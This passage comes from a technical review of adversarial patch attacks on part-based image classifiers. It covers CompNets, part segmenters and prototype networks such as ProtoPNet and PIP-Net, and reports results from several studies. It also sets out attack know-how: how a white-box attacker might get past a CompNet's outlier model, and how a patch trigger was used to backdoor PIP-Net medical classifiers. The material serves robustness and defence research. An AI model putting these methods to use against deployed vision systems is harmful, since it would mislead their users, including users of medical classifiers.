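Both groups had tested on small collections with few classes, most of them animals. PartImageNet++ made a larger test possible. Li and colleagues trained a segmenter on its 100,000 photographs with outlined parts and used it to label the parts in the rest of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. They gave the segmenter the correct class of each object so that it couldn't assign parts from another class.

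Their own classifier, MPM, is a ResNet-50 trained with extra layers that predict part maps at three resolutions. The developers remove these layers before use, so MPM's label need not depend on a part map. This makes MPM a network that has learned from part labels rather than a part-based classifier. They also trained a two-stage model of the kind Sitawarin and colleagues designed. All the models in the table had ordinary adversarial training at a limit of 4/255.

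| Classifier | Parameters in use | Clean accuracy | Attacked at 4/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two-stage part model | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

On 1,000 classes, the two-stage model's advantage over the ResNet-50 shrank to less than one percentage point in every column, although the two-stage model used more than twice as many parameters. The test covered 10,000 photographs, so sampling error alone is about one point in either direction for an accuracy near 38%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all of them were tested on the same photographs.

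There are several possible reasons for the smaller gain. The models had about 50 times as many training images as in the earlier study, so part labels may have helped less. The team's ResNet-50 was also stronger than earlier ones because it was trained better. Averaged over four kinds of attack, the best earlier ResNet-50 scored 17.1%, the team's own 19.3% and MPM 20.8%, so better general training added more (2.2 points) than part labels did (1.5 points). The comparison also didn't include TRADES, which had given part models their largest advantage in robustness.

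Part labels could also lower accuracy under attack. When MPM was trained only on the photographs that people had outlined, its accuracy at 4/255 fell to 33.0%, and the researchers suspect overfitting. When part labels were applied only at the coarsest resolution, accuracy at 8/255 was 8.8%, lower than without any part labels.

Li and colleagues also tested MPM on the smaller class sets from the earlier studies. It scored 18.9% at 8/255 on the 125 categories where ROCK had scored 17.3%, and 43.7% on the 11 broad classes where Sitawarin and colleagues' model had scored 39.4%. They caution that the training data differed too much for a direct comparison.

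These tests used no patches either, but one of the attacks was somewhat closer to a patch. It limited the total change across all pixels and colours, rather than the change at each pixel. The limit was 75, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn 25 black pixels white, so the attacker can concentrate the changes on a few pixels. The ResNet-50 kept 5.0% accuracy and MPM 6.2%, though neither had trained on such attacks. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers far more pixels, 1,024, but it must keep its changes together, whereas this attacker can scatter them over the most sensitive places in the image. The low scores are a reason to doubt that these models would withstand patches, but that would need to be tested directly.

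The 2026 extension by Li and colleagues repeats these results and adds benchmarks for segmentation. The best of six segmenters reached an average precision of 32.0% on part outlines, or 47.4% under a more lenient standard that accepts rougher outlines. With more than 3,300 kinds of part to distinguish, identifying parts is still error-prone even without an attack.

### Checking a label against the parts

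Parts can also be used to check an ordinary classifier's label. In UnMask, which Freitas and colleagues published in 2020, a classifier labels the image and a separate detector, Mask R-CNN, extracts the parts. As Sitawarin and colleagues describe it, the system compares these parts with those expected for the label and treats the image as an attack if they don't match. If the classifier labelled the sailing boat from the first section "car", the detector should still find a hull and a sail, and the mismatch would reveal the attack.

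The check works as long as the attack misleads only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the check would also try to make the detector report wheels. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the UnMask team didn't evaluate UnMask against such an adaptive attack. A patch showing a recognisable wheel might influence both systems at once, since it provides false evidence for both the label and the part that the check looks for.

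### How far a patch could reach into the part map

No patch test of these segmenters is available, so the following account of where a patch might do damage is inferred from their design.

Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel patch lies within one cell of the downsampled model's 4 by 4 grid. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell measures 56 by 56 pixels, so the patch covers about a third of that cell. If the patch could change only the part labels beneath it, the average share of "wheel" in that cell could rise by at most 0.33, and the other 15 cells would stay the same. The small classifier might still be too sensitive to the change in that one cell, but most of its input would be correct.

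A segmenter built on ResNet-50 has no such guarantee, because its wide receptive field lets a patch affect part scores far beyond the patch's edge. Standard DeepLabv3+ also has a branch that averages features over the entire image and passes the result to every position. In the worst case, all 16 cells change, and the model assigns new labels to parts that the patch doesn't touch.

A wide receptive field also helps the segmenter, which can use the rest of the scene to reject, for example, a wheel in the sky. Adversarial training may also reduce a patch's influence on distant parts of the image. But these studies trained only against whole-image perturbations, and when Yang and colleagues attacked a network trained this way, plain patches covering less than 0.5% of the image reduced its accuracy to zero.

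ROCK is also vulnerable at the joints between parts, where a patch could be more effective than one that imitates a part. ROCK's score adds up probabilities over the area of each part, so a small fake part contributes little unless the patch also alters the cells around it. But if a narrow patch across a bird's neck makes the segmenter label those cells as background, the head no longer touches the body in the segmentation. The rule that connects them then contributes nothing to the score, even though nearly all of both parts is still visible.

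## Patch attacks on compositional models that can reject a region

Unlike the part segmenters, the compositional networks (CompNets) from the first section can leave a region out of the decision. Researchers have also tested them with adversarial patches, but only in black-box attacks.

### How a CompNet rejects a region

A CompNet keeps the lower layers of an ordinary network and replaces the last ones with a calculation of how well each class explains the features. In the version tested with patches, the lower layers come from VGG-16 and turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 feature vectors. Kortylewski and colleagues compare each vector with every learned part cluster:

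match(i, k) = exp(σ × μ(k) · f(i)) / Z

Here f(i) is the feature vector at position i, and μ(k) is the centre of cluster k. Both have length 1, so their dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. The constant σ, set to 30, makes the match fall steeply as their directions diverge, and the constant Z scales the result to a probability density.

Two explanations then compete for each position:

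object(i) = sum over clusters k of α(i, k) × match(i, k)

outlier(i) = sum over clusters k of β(k) × match(i, k)

For a given class, the weight α(i, k) represents how likely cluster k is at position i under the model. For a car seen from the side, it is high for the wheel cluster near the bottom corners. The weight β(k) represents how common the cluster is in photographs that contain none of the target objects, and it is the same for every position and class. The β weights define the outlier model, called the occluder model in the first section. This model has five sets of β values, some suited to plain surfaces and others to textured ones, and uses whichever set fits best.

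The likelihood of a class is

likelihood = product over positions i of max[(1 − q) × object(i), q × outlier(i)]

where q is a fixed probability that something covers the object at a given position. Each class has four sets of α values, roughly one per viewpoint, and the best-fitting set determines its score. The published equations for running the network add up the values instead of multiplying them, so the program may weight positions differently from this formula.

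In an example with invented numbers, an attacker pastes a wheel-like patch into the photograph of the sailing boat from the first section to get the label "car". The feature under the patch fits the wheel cluster so well that the other clusters hardly matter, and its match counts as 1. The wheel cluster has a β of 0.02, and q is 0.3.

| Place of the fake wheel | Class | α for a wheel there | Object: 0.7 × α | Outlier: 0.3 × 0.02 | Value used |
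|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the sky | Car | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.006 (outlier) |
| In the sky | Boat | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.006 | 0.006 (outlier) |
| Where a car's front wheel belongs | Car | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.006 | 0.42 (object) |
| Where a car's front wheel belongs | Boat | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.006 (outlier) |

When the fake wheel is placed in the sky, the outlier model explains it better than either class does. Both classes then get the same value, so the patch gives the car no advantage. Without the outlier model, it would favour the car by 10 to 1. When the patch is placed where a car's front wheel belongs, it still favours the car by 70 to 1, compared with 600 to 1 without the outlier model.

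A patch that the model rejects can still do harm by hiding useful evidence. Suppose that, at one position, a piece of sail gives the boat class a value of 0.35, while the car class gets only 0.006 from the outlier model. If the patch covers the sail, both classes get 0.006, and the boat loses its 58-to-1 advantage at that position.

The formula limits how much the patch can favour the car at any one position, but a patch usually affects many positions. With VGG-16's standard layer sizes, each feature responds to a region 100 pixels wide. A square patch covering 10% of the image is about 71 pixels wide. Near the centre, such a patch can affect more than half of the 196 positions, though many of them only weakly.

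Kortylewski and colleagues tested the CompNet without an attacker. They trained on fully visible vehicles and then covered 60 to 80% of each vehicle in the test images. With textured boxes as the covering, VGG-16 classified 59.5% of the images correctly and the CompNet 82.1%. With cut-out pictures of natural objects, VGG-16 classified 62.2% correctly and the CompNet 88.1%. The CompNet located plain white or noisy boxes better than textured ones, so it may be weaker against textured patches.

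This robustness depends on training as well as design. In a version built on the newer network ResNeXt, Kortylewski and colleagues removed the training terms that reward the model for fitting the features as well as separating the classes. This lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 59.0% on images with textured boxes covering 60 to 80% of the vehicle.

### Patches on vehicles and other objects

An adversarial patch is a harder obstruction because the attacker optimises its content and position. In *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020), Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues attacked three models on PASCAL3D+, a dataset that earlier CompNet research had used to classify 12 kinds of object. On clean images, an ordinary VGG-16 was 98.8% accurate. A second VGG-16, trained on images with randomly placed patches by the method of *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020),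 was 96.0% accurate. The third model, a CompNet trained without attacked images, was 98.2% accurate.

The team used two attacks. One was the texture attack of Yang and colleagues, which cuts patches from a dictionary of class textures. The other came from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, and needs no dictionary. In its basic patch version, it starts with randomly placed coloured squares inside the patch. At each step the program either moves the patch or changes some of its pixels, and for an untargeted attack it keeps the change only if this reduces

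margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. The search makes smaller changes as it proceeds so that it can refine a promising patch.

The table shows attack success rates. Where there are several patches, they share the stated area.

| Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-16, adversarially trained | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One textured patch, 1% of the image | 33.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
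| One textured patch, 10% | 91.6% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
| One textured patch, 50% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 71.8% |
| Four textured patches, 10% | 95.4% | 79.5% | 24.9% |
| Eight textured patches, 10% | 94.1% | 95.7% | 49.2% |
| One Sparse-RS patch, 10% | 99.6% | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| Targeted, one textured patch, 10% | 52.6% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| Targeted, four textured patches, 10% | 88.0% | 53.3% | 8.2% |
| Targeted, one Sparse-RS patch, 10% | 84.7% | 33.5% | 5.8% |

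The CompNet was the most robust model in every row, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But splitting the same area into eight patches raised the attack's success from 7.8% to 49.2%, perhaps because small patches can cover several separate parts of an object. Cosgrove and colleagues report no comparison with plain patches of the same size, so it is unclear how many of these errors come from covering the object and how many from false evidence.

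Sparse-RS produced the attacker's target label about a third as often as it produced any error on the CompNet, compared with 85% as often on the ordinary VGG-16. One would expect this difference if the CompNet mostly rejects patches, which then cause errors only by covering the object.

In one of the team's examples, the texture attack pasted in recognisable wheels. The CompNet marked them as obstructions and still gave the right label, so it can ignore a fake part that a person would recognise. However, this single example doesn't show how often the model would accept a wheel placed exactly where the target class should have one.

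Some failures involved hidden parts. In one photograph of a car, signs covered part of the door and a window before the attack. In another image, which had little contrast, the patches covered the wheels. The CompNet can therefore locate a patch correctly and still assign the wrong label. It also tends to mark ordinary background as an obstruction.

Cosgrove and colleagues suggest letting a system output "uncertain" when much of the object is covered, so that it can rely on other sensors or act more cautiously. They didn't test this. An "uncertain" output would prevent some wrong labels, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from recognising an object could succeed with any large obstruction.

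### The cost on traffic signs

The CompNet did much worse on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. Its clean accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16. Many of its errors came from confusing speed-limit signs, which differ only in their digits.

The likelihood formula helps explain this. A model that must account for every position gets most of its score from the features that the signs share, such as the red ring. Only a few positions distinguish "30" from "70", and small variations elsewhere can outweigh them. The clusters were also too general, since different speed limits shared the same ones. In *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, a 2019 paper on an earlier version of the model, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues gave the related reason that compositional models learn to describe the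 data as a whole, while ordinary networks learn to tell classes apart.

The same problem makes traffic signs easy to attack. If a patch hides the first digit of "30", the remaining zero and red ring fit several other speed limits equally well. Rejecting the patch doesn't recover the missing digit. One textured patch over 1% of the image misled the CompNet on 23.7% of the traffic signs it had classified correctly, but on only 2.7% of the PASCAL3D+ images.

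Cosgrove and colleagues tried to improve accuracy with part-based fine-tuning. They trained the network to predict the class from each feature vector separately and used only the most confident position:

p(class y) = max over positions i of softmax(W × f(i)) for class y

where W is a learned table of weights. This rewards features that identify a class by themselves, and separate clusters for "30" and "70" emerged. The compositional model then used the new clusters in the usual way. Accuracy rose to 75.9%, but so did the success rates of both attacks.

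To recover more accuracy, the team used a two-stage rule from the 2019 paper. An ordinary network classifies the image first, and its label is kept if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the CompNet classifies it. The last two columns of the table are calculated here by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed, to estimate the share of all images that each model still classifies correctly under attack. The test used 1,000 photographs, with patches covering 1% of each image.

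| Model | Clean accuracy | Success of textured patch | Success of Sparse-RS | Correct under textured patch | Correct under Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.2% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 9% | 7% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 95.5% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 19% | 20% |
| CompNet | 61.7% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 47% | 35% |
| CompNet, fine-tuned | 75.9% | 40.6% | 64.2% | 45% | 27% |
| Fine-tuned and combined, threshold 0.99 | 85.1% | 36.4% | 66.0% | 54% | 29% |
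| Fine-tuned and combined, threshold 0.95 | 93.0% | 64.4% | 75.8% | 33% | 23% |

Cosgrove and colleagues describe the loss of robustness from fine-tuning as slight, although attack success rose by 17 and 20 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from signs that the model had only just learned to classify correctly and were therefore easy to attack. The share of images still classified correctly hardly changed under the textured patch, but it fell by about 7 points under Sparse-RS, so the fine-tuned model did lose some robustness.

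The combination with a threshold of 0.95 nearly matched VGG-16 on clean images but lost much of the CompNet's protection. Against Sparse-RS, it was only slightly better than the adversarially trained VGG-16. The two-stage rule treats low confidence as a sign that something may be covering the object, which works for many accidental obstructions. But an adversarial patch can make the ordinary network confident in the wrong label, in which case the CompNet is not used. The stricter threshold of 0.99, used with a different confidence setting, gave the best result against textured patches but lowered clean accuracy to 85.1%.

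The loss of accuracy extends beyond traffic signs. Kortylewski and colleagues compared two CompNets with a ResNeXt trained on partly masked images, using randomly chosen ImageNet classes. On clean images, the larger CompNet was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the ResNeXt with 25 classes and 2.9 points less accurate with 100. When natural objects covered 60 to 80% of the target, the larger CompNet was more accurate, but its advantage shrank from 8.4 points with 25 classes to 5.5 with 100. PASCAL3D+ was therefore a favourable test for CompNets, because its classes are few and clearly different.

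### Attacks aimed at the outlier model

Neither attack on CompNets had a component designed to get past the outlier model. Both accounted for it indirectly, because the scores they used already reflected its rejections. But once every class assigns a position to the outlier model, a small change to the patch affects all classes equally at that position, so the scores give little indication of how to change the patch to avoid rejection.

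A white-box attacker would have better information, because CompNets learn by following gradients through the whole calculation and the attacker could follow the same gradients. For example, the attacker could omit the outlier term at first and optimise the patch until the target class explained it better than the outlier model did. The attacker could use the α values to find which part the target class expects at each position, and so where to put a fake wheel. The patch could also change the features of nearby real parts until the CompNet rejects those parts too. How well such attacks would work is unknown.

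Results on other networks show that black-box attacks can underestimate a model's vulnerability. Croce and colleagues attacked a VGG network on ImageNet with patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Their best black-box attack succeeded on 87.8% of images, and a white-box attack succeeded on 98.3%. For targeted attacks with patches of 40 by 40 pixels, the gap was wider, with success rates of 72.7% for black-box and 99.4% for white-box. Yang and colleagues' texture attack, limited to one patch, produced the target label in only 5.1% of cases on the same network. The texture attack's low targeted success against the CompNet is therefore weak evidence that the CompNet is robust.

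There is also a precedent among classifiers that, like CompNets, choose the class whose model best explains the image. Croce and colleagues attacked two such classifiers for handwritten digits, whose developers had reported strong robustness. With changes to at most 12 pixels, the developers' own attack produced error rates of 31% and 23%. Sparse-RS, also a black-box attack, raised them to 55% and 51% on 100 test images.

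The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) lists CompNets as inherently robust and describes them as an effective defence. A limited literature search found no white-box or adaptive patch tests to support this, and no patch tests of any later CompNet. Two successors, *vMFNet* (2022) and *Compositionally Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023), use the same kind of part clusters to segment medical images and aim to cope with scans from different sources.

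## Attacks on networks that compare image regions with prototypes

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet have no counterpart to the outlier model of a CompNet, so they can't set a region aside as clutter.

### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet compares its prototypes with a grid of feature vectors, for example 7 by 7. Each prototype belongs to one class, and during training the program replaces it with the closest feature vector from a training image of that class. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, give the rule for comparing a prototype with one position in the grid:

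similarity = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

Here d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a small constant. The rest of the calculation is

activation of a prototype = highest similarity at any position

class score = sum over prototypes of weight × activation

A class's weights start at 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero.

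A prototype's activation is its maximum similarity across positions, so it is the same whether one position matches the prototype or all 49 do. The activation also doesn't depend on where the match is, so a wheel in the sky counts as much as a wheel under a car.

This example returns to the sailing boat, with invented numbers. Each class has two prototypes, and ε is 0.0001. The hull and sail prototypes each have an activation of 2.4 (a squared distance of 0.1), and the car-window prototype has an activation of 0.7. The attacker adds a patch that changes only the wheel prototype's activation.

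| Best match for the wheel prototype | Squared distance | Wheel activation | Boat score | Car score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3 | 0.3 | 4.30 | −1.40 | Boat |
| Patch that matches as well as a real part | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3.25 | 0.70 | Boat |
| Patch that matches more closely | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.15 | 2.90 | Car |
| Patch that matches exactly | 0 | 9.2 | −0.15 | 7.50 | Car |

A fake wheel that matches the prototype only as well as a real one doesn't change the label. But the score rises steeply as a match becomes very close, and an exact match counts almost four times as much as a typical real part. Real wheels differ from the one in the training photograph, whereas an attacker can optimise a patch to bring its features as close to the prototype as possible.

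The negative weights offer no protection here. When all classes have the same pattern of weights, the network always predicts the class whose own prototypes have the highest total activation, whatever the size of the negative weights.

The sum limits the attacker when there are more prototypes. With ten per class and similar numbers, the boat's prototypes would total 24 and the car's 3. One exact match would raise the car's total to only 11.9, so the attacker would need three to overtake the boat. However, a single patch might supply all three, because the network computes each maximum separately. One position can be the best match for several similar prototypes, and a patch usually affects more than one position.

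Later networks use other rules, which Soria and colleagues compare:

| Network | Activation of a prototype | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Best match by distance | log(1/ε), or 9.2 in the example |
| TesNet | Largest dot product with a feature vector | None, unless the network scales all feature vectors to length 1 |
| PIP-Net | Largest share at any position, where the shares of all prototypes at a position add up to 1 | 1 |
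| ProtoPool | Best match minus the average match over the image | Depends on the similarity formula |

PIP-Net limits a patch's influence the most, because no match can count for more than 1 and one position can't fully match two prototypes. ProtoPool subtracts the average match from the best match, which penalises prototypes that respond to the whole background, but a small patch can raise the best match while barely changing the average. The section on mathematical limits describes bounded voting, an alternative to taking the maximum.

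### Influence from outside the highlighted region

ProtoPNet explains a label by drawing a box around the region that best matches a prototype. The match depends on a feature vector with a wide receptive field, so pixels outside the box may also have contributed, although a viewer will probably assume that only the pixels inside it mattered.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured this effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each test image, they found the prototype with the highest activation and drew the smallest box that contained the top 10% of its similarity map. They then took 40 gradient steps to lower the activation, changing only pixels outside the box. If the activation depended only on pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

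They tested four networks on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, and averaged the results over three training runs. One of the networks, ProtoTree, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. "Shift of the box" is 1 minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover together.

| Network | Training | Activation lost | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
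|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Usual | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet | Modified | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | Usual | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet | Modified | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | Usual | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool | Modified | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | Usual | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
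| ProtoTree | Modified | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

With the usual training, ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its strongest activation even though nothing inside the box had changed. On average, 13.5 prototypes from wrong classes then had a higher activation than the attacked one. With VGG-16 instead of ResNet-34, ProtoPNet lost only 7.0% of the activation. Sacha and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to VGG's narrower receptive field.

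The accuracy figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because the attack was designed to weaken one prototype, not to change the label. It also differs from a patch in that it could alter nearly everything outside the box and removed evidence of a part instead of adding it. Still, it shows that changing one area of an image can affect how well a prototype matches another, so a patch might weaken the evidence for a bird's head without covering the head.

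The modified training is the most direct reply to this weakness. It has two components, and Sacha and colleagues varied how they combined them:

- An alignment loss passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside a prototype's highlighted region blacked out. It penalises any difference between the two similarity maps.
- Masking adds one to six rectangles of grey or noise to half of the training images. Each side of a rectangle measures between 10% and 50% of the image.

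Masking alone left ProtoPNet with 77.0% accuracy on the attacked bird images, higher than the combination in the table. On the Stanford Cars photographs, masking alone had almost no effect, but the combination raised accuracy after the attack from 78.1% to 86.4%. The alignment loss lengthened training by about 40%. The table may slightly overstate how well the method works, because for each network it shows whichever of nine variants did best on this benchmark.

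Both components should make it harder for a patch to disturb distant parts, and masking should also help when a patch covers a part. But neither trains the network to reject a patch that imitates a part. If a patch produces the best match for a prototype, the highlighted region will contain the patch, so the explanation can be perfectly aligned even when the label is wrong.

### Prototypes that switch to another part

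A prototype may also respond to different parts in different images. Huang, Xue and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), using the same bird photographs, on which people have marked 15 kinds of part, such as the eye, breast and leg. They placed a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point of highest activation and recorded which marked parts fell inside it.

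The stability score is the share of cases in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after the researchers add random noise to the image. The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of the test images of their class. The table shows results for networks built on ResNet-34.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
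| Ordinary network | – | – | 82.3% |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Only about one in seven of ProtoPNet's prototypes stayed on a single bird part. The stability score is strict, since a box that moves slightly and takes in one more part counts as a failure. At a score of 53.8%, nearly half of the prototypes failed, but some of them may have moved only slightly. Random noise is a weak test, but Huang and colleagues report that noise optimised to disturb the activations led to consistent conclusions.

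Their own network changes ProtoPNet in two main ways. The first addresses the loss of spatial detail in deeper layers by training the network so that the pattern of similarities between positions in a deep layer resembles the pattern in a shallow layer, where each feature describes a smaller area.

The second change removes the penalty for matching another class's prototypes. Chipping sparrows and field sparrows have nearly identical wings, and under ProtoPNet's rule a chipping-sparrow prototype has to respond to one wing and ignore the other. In the new rule, only a class's own prototypes count, and their weights are positive and add up to 1:

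class score = sum over the class's own prototypes of weight × activation

This makes the score a weighted average instead of a sum like ProtoPNet's, but averaging may not make the score harder to manipulate. The network measures similarity by a dot product, which has no fixed upper limit, so one very large activation could still dominate the average.

The change may also make it harder for an attacker to produce one particular wrong label. It raised the number of similar prototypes that each prototype has in other classes from 3.9 to 8.5, so a fake wing would tend to support several species at once. Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

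If a prototype doesn't consistently match the same object part, a person can't reliably tell from its picture what would activate it. A white-box attacker doesn't need the picture because they can follow the gradient. Poor stability therefore hampers a person checking the explanation more than it hampers the attacker.

### Attacks on the image, the prototypes and the training data

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied the security of prototype networks more broadly. Their work and the earlier research they cite cover three kinds of attack, which require different kinds of access:

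| What the attacker changes | Access required | Comparable to a patch on an image? |
|---|---|---|
| The input image | The image, and knowledge of the network or its outputs | Yes |
| The prototypes | The trained network itself | No |
| The training | The training data or process | No, although a patch may later trigger the planted behaviour |

Baniecki and Biecek cite Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) for attacks that change the image, who showed that a simple adversarial example could break ProtoPNet. Baniecki and Biecek's own experiments cover the other two kinds of attack.

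In the first experiment, they used ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer. After it had learned to recognise bird species, they replaced each prototype with the region from photographs of cars that had the most similar features, then retrained the final weights. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with one transformer and from 86.1% to 83.6% with another, but from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one of the modified networks, a bird's eye matched a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

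An attacker can't cause this change by putting a sticker on a photograph, because it requires altering the network. The experiment still shows that parts can have similar features when they share little more than a colour or a round shape. A piece of one object may therefore count as evidence for a part of another, as when the baseball was mistaken for a shark's mouth. But the researchers moved the prototypes to fit the cars, so the original eye prototype may respond less strongly to a headlight. They didn't test this by pasting headlights into bird photographs.

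The other experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger chosen by the attacker. The researchers trained PIP-Net to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then trained it further to change its answer whenever one of four small patches appeared in a corner of the image. The patches changed the label in about 85% of cases, and accuracy on images without a patch fell by no more than about 5 percentage points. In one version of the attack, the explanation stayed close to the original so that it didn't point to the trigger. In the other, it shifted to different evidence that seemed to support the new label.

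The trigger is a small patch, but it works because the attacker has trained the network to respond to it. An ordinary adversarial patch has to exploit features that the network learned from clean training data, so the result provides little evidence about how patches affect an untampered network.

The same study casts doubt on one possible safeguard, PIP-Net's intended ability to abstain when an image doesn't resemble its training data. Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to the medical models, which accepted about 65% of them as familiar and never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce the results published by PIP-Net's developers. A network that accepts a bird photograph as a skin lesion may also accept an unfamiliar patch.

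Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottleneck models would be harder to manipulate in these ways. These models learn from labelled examples to predict named features, such as wing colour, and then use those features to choose a class. An attacker can't swap the prototypes because there are none, and a person can compare the named features with the image. Baniecki and Biecek didn't attack such a model.

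In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) directly compared prototype models with ordinary ones by attacking the images given to eight classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled or blank. Two were ProtoPNets built on ordinary networks that the researchers also tested separately. They found that, judged by accuracy alone, the prototype models were as vulnerable to black-box attacks as ordinary models. Some had expected prototype models to be more robust, because an attacker would have to falsify the explanation as well as the label.

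Whether the ProtoPNets were more accurate than the ordinary networks they were based on depended on the attack. With two equally common classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy. Under Square Attack, the ProtoPNet based on VGG-16 had 50.0% accuracy and VGG-16 had 49.6%, while the ProtoPNet based on ResNet-20 had 33.4% and ResNet-20 had 0.4%. But when an attack developed on a substitute network could change a single pixel, the two ProtoPNets' accuracy fell to 54.6% and 50.0%, while both ordinary networks classified every image correctly.

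Printing and scanning the altered images made most of the attacks far less effective. Both ProtoPNets then kept at least 99.2% accuracy under all five attacks that queried the network directly. The images are very simple, in grey and only 40 by 50 pixels, so these figures may not carry over to photographs of objects. Acharya and colleagues didn't test the explanations, so it is unknown whether a person could have spotted the attacks from the highlighted regions.

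Adversarial training might reduce this vulnerability. Sourati and colleagues (2024), cited by Baniecki and Biecek, found that training on altered examples made ProtoPNets more robust, but those networks classified text. Sacha and colleagues modified the training of image classifiers and improved their accuracy under an attack with full access to the network, but the attack targeted a prototype and did not alter the highlighted region. A stricter test would place a patch anywhere in the image and optimise it to change the predicted label.

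### Proving that some activations are enough

Soria and colleagues worked on a different kind of assurance, called an abductive latent explanation. It consists of a list of activations from one image and a proof that any set of the network's internal ("latent") features consistent with that list would give the same label.

The simplest method adds activations to the list one at a time, starting with the highest. Any prototype not yet on the list must have an activation between the lowest possible value, which is zero for ProtoPNet, and the lowest value on the list. The method assumes that the unlisted activations take the values in this range that are worst for the predicted class, and it stops when that class would still have the highest score.

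In the boat example without a patch, the activations are 2.4 for the hull, 2.4 for the sail, 0.7 for the car window and 0.3 for the wheel:

| Activations on the list | Lowest possible boat total | Highest possible car total | Is "boat" certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 2.4 | 4.8 | No |
| Hull and sail | 4.8 | 4.8 | No, a tie is possible |
| Hull, sail and window | 4.8 | 1.4 | Yes |

Once the window's activation of 0.7 is on the list, the wheel's activation can't exceed 0.7, so the car class can't win. The proof requires three of the four activations.

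Other versions of the method list the similarity between a prototype and a particular position. If a feature vector lies close to one prototype, it can't also lie close to a second prototype that is far from the first. For distances, the triangle inequality expresses this as

|D − d₁| ≤ d₂ ≤ D + d₁

where D is the distance between the two prototypes, and d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the feature vector. Knowing D and d₁ therefore limits d₂ without measuring it.

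On the bird photographs, the simplest method needed an average of 314 activations for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 18 for PIP-Net. ProtoPNet's usual explanation shows only as many activations as one class has prototypes, typically ten. This list can illustrate the network's decision, but it often doesn't show whether other prototypes could have changed the label.

These proofs don't cover changed pixels. In the boat example, the proof holds as long as the hull, sail and window have the three highest activations, with the values given. A patch that raises the wheel's activation to 4.6 breaks that condition, so the label can change without contradicting the proof. A short list doesn't indicate robustness either, because it doesn't show how easily a patch could alter the activations on it.

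A guarantee against patches would also have to limit how far any permitted change to the pixels could move the features. Some methods reason about pixels, for example by explaining a label with a proof that a chosen set of pixels determines it as long as the other pixels change only within a stated limit. Soria and colleagues avoid this step because finding such explanations is computationally hard and requires solver programs that need a lot of computation.

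## Mathematical limits on what a patch can change

A guarantee against patches is possible when each local score depends on only a small square of the image. A patch then leaves most scores unchanged, and counting the squares it can overlap gives an upper limit on how many scores it can change. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and for which a proof shows that no patch of a stated size can change the prediction. Unlike accuracy measured in an attack test, certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under every attack within the stated conditions.

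### Counting the affected positions

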